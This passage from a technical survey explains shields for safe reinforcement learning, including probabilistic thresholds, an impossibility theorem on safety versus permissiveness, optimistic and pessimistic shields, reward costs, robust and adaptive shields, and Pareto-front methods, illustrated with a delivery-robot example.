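Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no agent can reach an unsafe state while one of these shields is on. They also prove maximal permissiveness, which they call minimal interference and which means that the shield never changes an action of a policy that was already safe.

Safety follows by induction. The agent starts in the winning region, every state there has at least one action that keeps the agent inside, and the shield allows only such actions.

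The shield is permissive in that it blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation within finitely many steps, whatever the agent does next. If every response the abstraction permits has a nonzero probability, then the violation does too. A policy with zero risk would therefore never take a blocked action, so blocking affects only unsafe policies.

Both arguments apply to one possible sequence of events at a time. This is enough when the risk must be zero, because the total risk is zero only if every sequence that ends badly has probability zero.

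A shield's safety guarantees hold only if the abstraction allows for everything the real environment does. If the abstraction also includes responses that never occur in reality, the shield may block harmless actions. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but can't ensure that the drone's vision system classifies an object correctly.

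### Allowing a little risk

The game treats improbable events the same as likely ones. If a sensor might fail once in a million readings, the shield has to account for a failure at any moment, which may leave no safe action.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues replace the game with a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to the environment's responses. They tested this on Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, after estimating from observation how the ghosts and the other forklifts move.

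For each action, the shield's designer computes the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Looking h steps ahead, this is

qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · vₕ₋₁(s′), summed over the possible next states s′,

where vₕ(s) is the smallest qₕ(s, a) over all actions. In a bad state v is always 1, and in every other state v₀ is 0. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on.

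The horizon h has to be finite for most tasks, because even a tiny risk per step becomes a near-certainty over unlimited time. Errors in the model also add up over longer horizons. But a shield with a short horizon can miss dangers that develop slowly. Jansen and colleagues looked ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

To make the computation feasible, the model leaves out everything that affects only the score, such as which dots Pac-Man has already eaten. In one maze this reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield is then computed piece by piece. The largest one still took about six hours on a single processor thread.

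The shield then compares each action's lowest achievable risk with a threshold. Jansen and colleagues use a relative one, which allows an action if

δ · qₕ(s, a) ≤ vₕ(s).

With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 all of them do. With δ = 0.5, an action may have up to twice the risk of the safest one. An absolute threshold ε instead allows any action with qₕ(s, a) ≤ ε. The two can disagree sharply, as these invented cases show:

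| Risk of safest action | Risk of another action | Is the other allowed, δ = 0.5? | Is the other allowed, ε = 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | No | Yes |
| 2% | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 70% | Yes | No, and neither is the safest |

A relative threshold always allows at least one action, but it is very strict when a risk-free action exists and very lax when every action is dangerous. An absolute threshold can block every action. An agent may reach a state where this happens through bad luck, because an earlier action that the shield allowed had a small chance of leading there.

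When every action would be blocked, the shield needs a fallback, such as braking or taking the safest action available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action whose risk is within a set margin of the safest action's risk. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar margin and also covers models whose transition probabilities are known only as ranges, by computing the worst case within those ranges.

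### Small risks that add up

An agent can pass either test at every step and still exceed the overall limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to a delivery robot. Suppose a collision ends the robot's shift. The robot passes two junctions, each with a shortcut that has its own 10% chance of a collision, and then a last stretch of road with an unavoidable 10% chance. The owner accepts a collision in at most 20% of shifts.

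| Shortcuts taken | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

At the first junction, the lowest achievable risk after taking the shortcut is 19%, because the robot could still skip the second shortcut. This is below an absolute threshold of 20%, so the shield allows the shortcut. If the robot gets through unharmed, the lowest achievable risk after taking the second shortcut is also 19%, so the shield allows that one too. A robot that takes both exceeds the owner's limit. With ten such junctions in a row, the shield would still allow every shortcut, and the total chance of a collision would be 69% if the robot took them all.

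Changing to a relative threshold doesn't help. At both junctions, the safest action has a 10% risk and the shortcut has a 19% risk, so any δ up to about 0.53 allows both shortcuts. Any higher δ blocks both, although the robot could take either one alone and stay within the limit.

Koenighofer and colleagues knowingly accept this problem. They consider three shield designs for a risky action that an agent can take only once without exceeding the limit. The shield could allow the action whenever the limit is still attainable from the current state, allow it only if the agent hasn't taken it before, or forbid it altogether. They prefer the first design, which ignores past risks. Forbidding the action can leave the agent with no permitted action in other environments. Designs that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of dangers it has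 already survived.

This last argument has some merit, because a robot that has come through the first shortcut unharmed is in the same position as one that went the long way round. But if the owner has promised that at most one shift in five will end in a collision, the robot will break that promise, which covers the whole shift, because more than one shift in four will end in a collision.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

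A shield can keep a record of earlier risks and deduct them from a budget, but this doesn't always make it both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield is both.

In the version for a limit of 0.5, chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent can take a safe action, which never causes harm, or a risky one, which always does. The starting point, the two sides and the two outcomes make up the five states. Three policies matter for the proof:

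| Policy | On the left | On the right | Chance of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-risky | Risky | Safe | 50% | Yes |
| Right-risky | Safe | Risky | 50% | Yes |
| Reckless | Risky | Risky | 100% | No |

Suppose that some shield is both safe and maximally permissive. The reckless policy is running, chance has sent the agent left, and the agent proposes the risky action. The shield can either block it or allow it:

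- If the shield blocks the action, it also blocks it for the left-risky policy, because the two policies have behaved identically up to this point. The left-risky policy is within the limit, so the shield isn't maximally permissive.
- If the shield allows the action, it has to interfere with the reckless policy on the right, since harm would otherwise be certain. But on the right the reckless policy is indistinguishable from the right-risky policy, which is also within the limit. The shield therefore interferes with a safe policy here too.

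The proof covers even shields with a perfect model, a complete memory of the current run and the ability to randomise, so better engineering can't get around the limit. Such a shield still has no information about what the agent would have done on the other side, and the limit applies to both sides together.

The same conflict arises at stricter limits above zero. Suppose the limit is 10% and the agent goes left with probability 5%, goes right with probability 5%, causes harm immediately with probability 5%, and causes no harm in the remaining 85% of cases. A risky action on one side brings the total probability of harm to exactly 10%, and risky actions on both sides bring it to 15%. At a limit of zero, the conflict disappears because the left-risky and right-risky policies are themselves unsafe.

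One solution is to require more information from the agent. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the state includes a safety level, and the agent chooses safety levels for the possible next states along with its action. Every memoryless policy that acts within this shield is safe. In the left-right example, an agent would have to declare in advance how much of its allowed risk it assigns to each side. An existing agent that only proposes actions therefore can't use this kind of shield without modification.

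### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield that has information only about the current run must rely on an assumption about all other runs. Heck and colleagues define one shield that uses a best-case assumption and another that uses a worst-case assumption.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else. Its budget is the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. Each choice uses up some of this budget:

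(probability of reaching this point) × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it).

The incurred risk is the sum of the risk taken over the run so far. The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk stays within the budget, and otherwise permits only the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else. The agent has to earn the right to take risks, and the amount it must earn is the highest possible risk at the start minus the limit. Each choice earns

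(probability of reaching this point) × (highest possible risk before the choice − highest possible risk after it).

The sum is the incurred safety, and the shield allows risky choices only when the sum reaches the required amount.

In the paper's numerical example, a policy takes the shortcut at the first of the two junctions with probability 0.5. The limit is again 0.2.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
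|---|---|---|
| Risk at the start | 0.1 (lowest achievable) | 0.271 (highest possible) |
| Risk after choosing the coin toss | ½ × 0.19 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.145 | ½ × 0.271 + ½ × 0.19 = 0.2305 |
| Difference | Incurred risk 0.045 | Incurred safety 0.0405 |
| Compared with | Budget 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | Required 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

If the policy goes on to take the second shortcut every time, its total risk is 0.2305, which is above the limit. The pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss because of this possibility. The optimistic shield allows the entire policy because each run stays within the limit of 0.1. By the second junction, the incurred risk is 0.0855 if the coin sent the robot down the first shortcut and 0.09 if it didn't.

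The pessimistic shield replaces the coin toss with the long way round. This earns 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, more than the required 0.071, so the robot may take the second shortcut. Its total risk is then 0.19.

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy. In exchange, it guarantees only weak safety, which means that what it lets the agent do in any one run is always consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it is only weakly permissive. It interferes only when the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy, as those of many safe agents are. With a limit of zero, both shields are identical to the classical shield. A shield with a relative threshold may lack even the weak guarantees.

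In the left-right example, the optimistic shield allows the risky action on both sides, and harm is certain if the agent takes it. The pessimistic shield blocks it on both sides, which leaves the whole 50% allowance unused.

### Saturated shields

In the left-right example, a less restrictive safe shield would allow the risky action only on the left or only on the right. Either shield would be saturated, which is Heck and colleagues' term for a safe shield that can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Other saturated shields let the agent take the risky action with a probability of up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, so the total risk is at most ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

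None of these shields allows every policy that another allows plus additional ones. The best one depends on the agent. A saturated shield exists for every environment and every limit, but the proof doesn't show how to find one.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields from records of the choices an agent tried to make. They start with the classical shield and go through the recorded choices one at a time. For each choice, they compute the risk of the most dangerous policy that the shield would allow if it also allowed that choice. They add the choice if that risk is within the limit and skip it otherwise. Every shield along the way is safe, and with enough data the shields approach a saturated one.

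The order of the records matters because a useless risky action early in the log can use up the allowance for a valuable one later. In the left-right example, the shield permits the risky action on whichever side appears first in the log.

An offline shield uses an existing log. An online shield starts with no data and, after each episode, adds the agent's blocked choices, so the agent may be able to make them the next time. The update has to wait until the episode is over. If the shield could add a choice during an episode, it would allow the risky action on whichever side, left or right, chance sent the agent, and the reckless policy would then cause harm every time.

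### How the shields compare in practice

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, two delivery tasks for a drone, and a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. In each one, they used three limits and ran a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random.

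The next table covers the greedy agents under a limit of 20%. In each cell, the first number is the chance of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The additive shield is a variant of the relative threshold that uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. The memoryless shield is a version of the offline shield that uses only the current state to decide which actions to block.

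| Environment | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% | 12.5% / 97% | 12.5% / 74% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87% | 9.7% / 91% | 15.5% / 92% |
| Drone, smaller model | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% | 5.4% / 24% |
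| Drone, larger model | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% | 0% / 16% |

A zero-risk shield can be very restrictive. In the corridor, the classical shield blocked 98% of the greedy agent's actions, even though the agent was already within the limit without a shield.

In two of these environments, the additive shield allowed every action and the agent exceeded the limit. Overall, it failed to keep the risk within the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit. But on the larger drone model, it met the limit and allowed 92% of actions, compared with 74% for the offline shield. For a fixed agent and a known model, an owner could compute the total risk directly and use the additive shield wherever it meets the limit. The other shields' guarantee is more useful when the agent is still learning and its policy keeps changing.

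The shields built from data also blocked actions by some agents that needed no shield. On the smaller drone model with a risk limit of 20%, the timid agent had a risk of only 1.4% without a shield, but the offline shield still blocked about 15% of its actions. The blocked actions were presumably missing from the log. The impossibility theorem doesn't explain the blocking, since a shield made for this agent alone could have allowed all its actions. The random agent did even worse on this model, where neither the online nor the offline shield allowed it more than the classical one did, probably because an agent that acts at random seldom repeats the same history.

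Not using the history helps because once the memoryless shield has allowed an action in a state, it can allow that action on every later visit. It allowed the random agent 81% of its actions, compared with 72% for the offline shield. For the greedy agent on the larger drone model, however, it was no better than the classical shield.

The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive one. The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues also behaved like the classical shield, because every environment offered a way to avoid all risk. When the safest action has zero risk, this threshold blocks every riskier action for any positive δ.

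The shields built from data used as much as about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with roughly 10 or less for most of the others. In most of the tests, the offline shield came close to its highest permissiveness within 40,000 construction steps. Even the slowest shield, the online one, made about 700 decisions per second. The largest model had about 87,000 states, far fewer than the Pac-Man mazes. All of these shields need a fully known model.

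## What shields cost in reward and in learning speed

The share of actions a shield blocks is a poor predictor of how much reward the agent loses. An agent loses nothing from a blocked action if a permitted one earns as much reward. When a shield does reduce reward, the loss has three possible causes, each with a different remedy.

### Three sources of lost reward

The safety rule itself may forbid a profitable action. If a shield blocks every route with any risk of a near-collision, the delivery robot can use only Slow and delivers 4 parcels per shift. Under a limit of one near-collision on average, it delivers 6. The two-parcel loss comes from the owner's choice of the stricter rule, so a robot trained under a cost limit of zero would have the same loss, and improving the shield would not recover it.

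The shield's model may also overstate the danger. Suppose the city closes the footpath along Middle, which ends near-collisions on that route, but the model still includes the pedestrians. A zero-risk shield keeps blocking Middle, and the robot delivers 4 parcels instead of 8 without being any safer.

Finally, a shield may have to block safe policies to keep its guarantee. Suppose the limit is one near-collision on average and the shield receives only the route proposed for the current shift. A robot that proposes Middle may be choosing between Slow and Middle by coin toss, which is within the limit, or taking Middle every day, which exceeds it. The shield receives the same proposal in both cases, so it has to block Middle. The best remaining route is Detour, with 5.5 parcels instead of 6.

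| Source of the loss | Parcels without it | Parcels with it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule allows no risk instead of an average of 1 | 6 | 4 | A different rule |
| The model wrongly treats Middle as risky | 8 | 4 | Better data |
| The shield receives only the proposed route | 6 | 5.5 | More information from the agent |

### Why a shielded agent may learn faster

An agent that runs into a hazard early in an episode often learns nothing about how to earn reward. Suppose an untrained agent has to make 20 moves beside a pool of lava, and each random move has a 10% chance of ending in it. The agent gets past the lava in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its episodes. If a shield removes that risk, the agent gets past the lava in every episode and has about eight times as many chances to find the goal. The shield also leaves the agent fewer actions to compare in each state.

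Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with hazards. In the first task, the agent has to cross slippery tiles near lava to reach a goal, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. In the second task, it has to avoid an adversary. It receives −1 if it is caught and loses 0.01 with each step.

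They used menu shields with different absolute thresholds for the risk of an action, and averaged five training runs per setting. They present the results as curves, which they describe as follows:

| Task | Risk threshold | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 0.001 | High early in training | Few |
| Lava | 0.01 | High early in training | Few |
| Lava | No shield | Reasonable in the end | Continue throughout training |
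| Adversary | 0 | Agent quickly learns to reach the goal | Agent consistently avoids capture |
| Adversary | No shield | Low throughout | Rise steadily |

These results are better evidence about learning speed than about how much reward is lost to safety. Both tasks subtract reward for a violation, so a shield raises the measured reward by preventing violations. An agent that reaches the goal in 90% of episodes and falls into the lava in the rest averages 0.8, while one that takes a longer route and never falls in gets 1. The lava task also has no penalty per step, so the longer route loses little reward. Both of its thresholds are strict, and a test at 10% or 20% might have shown whether taking more risk could raise the reward.

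The second task shows that an overly pessimistic model can be harmless. The adversary follows a fixed patrol, but the shield is built for an adversary that always does whatever is worst for the agent. The agent still learned the task quickly, presumably because it had a good route that was safe even against such an adversary.

### Miscredited corrections and missing shields

Pranger and Könighofer note that a correcting shield can bias what the agent learns. Suppose a shield replaces a robot's choice of the Fast route with Slow and allows every other route. What the robot learns from this depends on how the learning algorithm records the correction.

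If the algorithm records that the robot proposed Fast and delivered 4 parcels, the robot learns to propose Middle, which delivers 8. The robot does deliver 4 parcels when it proposes Fast with the shield on, even though Fast itself would deliver a different number.

If the algorithm credits the 4 parcels only to Slow, its estimate for Fast never changes. A robot whose estimate for Fast started above 8 would propose Fast every morning and deliver 4 parcels, even though the shield would allow Middle.

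Corrections can also distort the updates of algorithms such as PPO, which are computed as if the recorded actions came from the agent's own policy. If the policy chooses Slow 1% of the time but corrections raise its share to 50%, Slow appears in the data 50 times as often as it would under the policy alone.

These choices matter even more if someone removes the shield after training. A robot that has learned to propose Middle will keep proposing it if its policy is frozen. If the robot continues to learn, it will probably switch to Fast after trying it once, because that trial will bring in 10 parcels and its reward doesn't include near-collisions.

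With a menu shield, the agent never tries the blocked actions, so its value estimates for them may stay at their starting values. In a task that gives a negative reward for every step, the estimates for permitted actions can all be negative. A blocked action whose estimate is still zero would then rank first once the shield was removed. A designer who wants to remove the shield has to find another way to train the agent to avoid harm, and test it without the shield.

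### Finding the best safe policy

An agent can avoid the third kind of loss by giving the shield more information. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that its method is safe throughout training and that the method's optimal solution earns as much reward as any safe policy can. The method covers safety rules with several layers. One rule in the experiments is that, with probability of at least 90%, the agent must always remain in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of never reaching an unsafe state. The paper suggests that a human might need to take over in states where that chance is lower.

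The method turns the original problem into an augmented one:

1. Each state comes with promises, which are the probabilities with which the agent undertakes to satisfy the parts of the safety rule from that point on.
2. At each step, the agent chooses a probability for every available action, along with new promises for each state that might come next.
3. The shield allows this choice only if some policy can keep each new promise, and if the new promises, averaged over the possible next states, are at least as high as the current ones.

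The shield therefore restricts probability distributions over actions instead of individual actions. With this kind of shield, the delivery robot would submit its coin flip between Slow and Middle as a single choice. The shield could allow the coin flip but reject taking Middle every time, so the robot would regain the half parcel it lost above.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that receive only proposed actions. In their left-right example, where a risky action always causes harm and the limit is 50%, the agent would now have to declare its promises before chance sends it either way:

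| Policy | Promised safety on the left | Promised safety on the right | Average | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on the left only | 0% | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| Risk on the right only | 100% | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| Risk on both sides | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |

An agent planning to take the risk on both sides could declare the same promises as the first policy, but the shield would then allow it only safe actions on the right.

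Optimality is guaranteed because every policy in the augmented problem satisfies the safety rule in the original one, and every safe policy in the original problem has a counterpart in the augmented one with the same return. The agent can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for the best safe policy. Another theorem extends the safety guarantee to random mixtures of allowed choices, which covers exploration during training.

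In practice, a neural network proposes the probabilities and promises. If they break a condition, the algorithm blends them with a known safe choice until they meet every condition. The agent learns with PPO, which may not find the best policy, so the proof of optimality applies to an exact solution, not to every trained agent. The method also requires a correct model of everything relevant to safety.

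The experiments covered four tasks, including a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states. They compared a 90% requirement with a 50% one but included no agent without a safety rule, so they don't show how much the rule reduced reward.

### Shields for uncertain models

A shield whose model is estimated from data must allow for error in that model to keep its guarantee, and this makes harmless actions look dangerous. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each transition probability and assume the worst value in it.

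The number of samples determines how pessimistic this is. If an action has never caused a crash, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its crash probability is:

| Trials without a crash | Highest plausible crash probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 20,000 | 0.018% |

Under a 5% risk limit, a shield would block this action until it had 72 trials without a violation. The actual method needs more because it divides its allowance for error among all the transitions in the model.

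They also prove a bound on how much reward the agent loses to model error, and it resembles the earlier price of a safety margin. Suppose the errors in the model can make a policy look riskier by at most e. Suppose also that some very safe policy stays below the risk limit by at least κ, even in the worst case. The best safe policy might then appear to exceed the limit by e. The agent can compensate by following the very safe policy on a fraction w of its runs, as long as

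(1 − w)e ≤ wκ, which requires w ≥ e/(κ + e).

In the theorem, e is the largest error in the transition probabilities multiplied by a bound on how long a run takes to settle into safety or failure. If e is 1 percentage point and κ is 4, the agent needs the very safe policy on a fifth of its runs. If κ is also 1 percentage point, it needs that policy on half of them. When the total return always lies between −B and B, the lost reward is at most 2Bw, where w is the share of runs that use the very safe policy. The full bound also includes a loss from approximating the worst-case risk.

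The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with three seeds per setting. With few samples, the robust shields kept the agent well within the risk limit but reduced its reward. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, no shield could be built from the smallest samples, because no policy could meet the limit under the worst-case model. With many samples, the reward came close to that achieved with a shield that used the true model.

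A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high reward from small samples, but it frequently broke the safety limit. The robust shields therefore lost reward partly because they guarded against errors that did occur in these tests.

Before training, the method has to sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which it does in a simulator. Its guarantee covers only the agent's later training, so a robot without a simulator would need another way to collect the data.

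### Learning the model along the way

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes the need for a separate round of sampling. The agent records what happens as it trains, and the algorithm periodically updates the model and the shield. The designer must know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

Early in training, the model's estimates are so uncertain that almost every action looks unsafe, and the shield may keep the agent from collecting the data that would show otherwise. The algorithm therefore ignores the shield on 5% of steps and picks at random from all available actions. This happens about five times in a 100-step episode, so the shield cannot guarantee safety during training. In two of the five test environments, agents that explored only within the shield failed to find better routes.

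One of these environments, called Gravity, separates the cost of the rule from the cost of learning the model. The agent earns reward at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well and has to avoid falling in. The shields tolerate a 5% risk over the next 100 steps. The results are averages over 100 training runs:

| Shield in Gravity | Final reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
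| Based on the true model | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Based on the learned model | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The shield with the true model reduced reward by about 10.5. Learning the model instead reduced it by a further 11.6 and left the agent about as safe. The first loss may include some reward that a less restrictive shield could recover, and the second includes reward lost because it is harder to learn under a shield that keeps changing.

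The shield's lookahead, the number of future steps it considers, also had a large effect. The following results are for learned models. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger comes later, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Lookahead | Gravity: reward | Unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
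| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

In Gravity, removing each percentage point of risk reduced reward more as the agent became safer. Raising the shield's lookahead from 6 to 25 reduced reward by about 0.1 per percentage point of risk removed, and raising it from 75 to 100 reduced reward by about 1.8 per point. In Crossroads, agents with a shield lookahead of 75 or less ended with exactly the same reward and risk as an agent without a shield.

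Changing the shield can also disrupt learning. In three environments, reward fell after an update because the agent had to adapt to a different set of permitted actions. In Antlion, where the agent has to get around a predator, updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. But in an environment with sinkholes, updating every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the reward from 57.05 to 84.78 at about the same risk.

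A pessimistic shield was not always the safest choice. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data on it. The data reduced the uncertainty about that route, so it looked safer than alternatives the agent had rarely tried. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route, even though a safer one may have existed.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A shield can also look further ahead without a full model by judging a whole manoeuvre at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does this with options, which are sequences of actions such as driving to the next intersection. A designer supplies the options and logical rules that give the probability that each step is safe. The algorithm then learns from experience how likely the agent is to complete each option safely.

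Small risks at each step can add up to a large risk over a whole manoeuvre. If every step is 99% safe, a shield that checks one step at a time finds little wrong with any of them, but the chance of completing 50 steps safely is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

This shield makes unsafe options less likely instead of blocking them. It multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent has two options that it would choose equally often without the shield, and their estimated safety is 95% and 5%. With the shield, it will choose the second one 5% of the time. The method therefore reduces harm but doesn't guarantee a limit on it.

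Ascari and colleagues tested it in a simulated city, with ten seeds per method. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, and a violation ended the episode. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of being forced to repeat its previous action, so it couldn't always brake in time. Every method learned an optimal or nearly optimal policy there, and option shielding reduced the violations during training:

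| Compared with | Safety estimates learned beforehand | Safety estimates learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| Shield on single steps | 98% fewer violations | 75% fewer |
| Lagrangian method with options | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Penalty in the reward, with options | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |

Since the returns were similar, the shield made training much safer with little or no loss of final reward. The counts in the first column are less impressive than they look, because an agent first needs experience to learn the safety estimates, and the counts probably leave out any violations from that phase. The tests also assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors.

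On the larger map, the agent with a shield on single steps committed few violations but never learned to reach the destination. The shield probably wasn't the cause, because the agent that chose single steps without a shield also failed. Agents that chose among options could solve the task with or without a shield. With safety estimates learned during training, option shielding cut violations by 87% compared with unshielded options and by 83% compared with the Lagrangian method.

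### When actions are continuous

A robot that can choose any speed and turning rate has infinitely many actions, so a shield can't check each one. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) starts from a shield that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The shield predicts the robot's path over a short horizon and searches for the speeds closest to the agent's proposal that keep a minimum distance from the four nearest obstacles. It needs a model of how the robot moves, but not of the rest of the environment.

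This standard design has two weaknesses. Near several obstacles, there may be no path that meets every distance requirement, and the calculation then produces no action. The shield may also restrict exploration so much that the agent earns less reward, partly because the shield looks only a short way ahead.

Dawood and colleagues replace the minimum distances with penalties that grow as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. Leaving out a term that favours small movements, the shield minimises

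R₀ · (proposed action − executed action)² + Σ ω/(distance to obstacle).

A large R₀ keeps the robot's action close to the one the agent proposes, and a large ω keeps the robot away from obstacles. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a wall, the agent proposes driving straight towards it at 1 metre per second, and the shield has a lookahead of half a second. With R₀ = 1, the shield slows the robot to about 0.92 metres per second if ω is 0.1, and to about 0.53 if ω is 1.

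A second learning agent, the supervisor, adjusts these weights as the robot moves. It learns to avoid collisions while staying close to the first agent's proposals. It has no information about the robot's destination, so it has less to learn and should cause fewer collisions before it becomes useful.

In simulation, their robot reached more goals than robots with standard shields and had fewer collisions than robots trained with constrained reinforcement learning. They also demonstrated the shield on a real robot. Their main measure is the number of goals reached per collision. It shares a weakness with other such ratios, which is that it would rank 20 goals with one collision above 100 goals with ten. The gain in goals also comes with a weaker form of safety, because the shield replaces a fixed minimum distance with a penalty that can be outweighed. If the supervisor sets ω too low, the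 shield will let the robot drive closer to a wall than that minimum would have allowed.

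## Computing the Pareto front of reward and safety

Comparing trade-offs requires several policies, ideally ones that cover the whole Pareto front. The usual methods for finding them combine reward and safety into a single optimisation problem and solve it repeatedly with different settings. Some methods can't reach every point on the front.

### Weighted sums, limit sweeps and the Tchebycheff method

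A weighted sum maximises R(π) − λC(π) for a series of weights λ, while a limit sweep maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d for a series of limits d.

The Tchebycheff method starts from an ideal point, which combines the highest reward any policy earns, R\*, with the lowest cost any policy incurs, C\*. Usually no single policy achieves both. The method then minimises the largest weighted shortfall from that point,

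max{ w_R · (R\* − R(π)), w_C · (C(π) − C\*) },

for a series of weights w_R and w_C.

For the delivery robot, the ideal point is 10 parcels and 0 near-collisions. If the robot must commit to a single route and w_R is 1, the three methods pick these routes:

| Route | Weighted sum, λ | Limit sweep, d | Tchebycheff, w_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | below ⅔ | 5 or more | below 0.4 |
| Middle | ⅔ to 2 | 2 up to 5 | 0.4 to 2.25 |
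| Detour | never | 1 up to 2 | 2.25 to 6 |
| Slow | above 2 | below 1 | above 6 |

No weighted sum selects Detour, although no other single route dominates it. Detour scores at least as well as Middle only if 5.5 − λ ≥ 8 − 2λ, which means λ ≥ 2.5, and at least as well as Slow only if 5.5 − λ ≥ 4, which means λ ≤ 1.5. On a graph of parcels against near-collisions, Detour lies below the straight line from Slow to Middle, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. Someone who tried every λ might wrongly conclude that the robot has no option between Slow and Middle.

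A limit of 1 selects Detour directly. The Tchebycheff method with w_C = 4.5 also selects it, because Detour's largest shortfall is 4.5, compared with 22.5 for Fast, 9 for Middle and 6 for Slow.

If the robot may randomise, failing to find Detour doesn't matter, because the coin flip between Slow and Middle dominates it. But a weighted sum can't single out a mixture, so the user has to find the corners of the front and join them with straight lines. The Tchebycheff method with w_C = 4.5 finds a mixture directly. This mixture uses Middle on about 46% of shifts and averages 5.8 parcels and 0.9 near-collisions.

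A limit sweep can miss points on the Pareto front that lie between the limits it tests. With limits of 0, 2.5 and 5, a robot confined to one route would take Slow, Middle and Fast, and the owner would never find Detour. A robot that may randomise would deliver 4, 8.33 and 10 parcels on average. Linear interpolation between the first two results gives 7.47 parcels at a limit of 2, but the robot could deliver 8.

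The Tchebycheff method has a different weakness, which is that only the largest shortfall counts. Suppose a fifth route offers 5.5 parcels and 0.5 near-collisions. It dominates Detour, but with w_C = 4.5 the largest shortfall is 4.5 for both, so the method might return either. A smooth version avoids this by letting every shortfall count a little. Writing x_R and x_C for the two weighted shortfalls, it minimises

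μ · log(exp(x_R/μ) + exp(x_C/μ)).

When μ is small, this is close to the larger shortfall. When μ is large, it behaves like a weighted sum and can miss the same solutions. With the weights above and the original four routes, the choice is still Detour at μ = 1 but becomes Slow at μ = 10.

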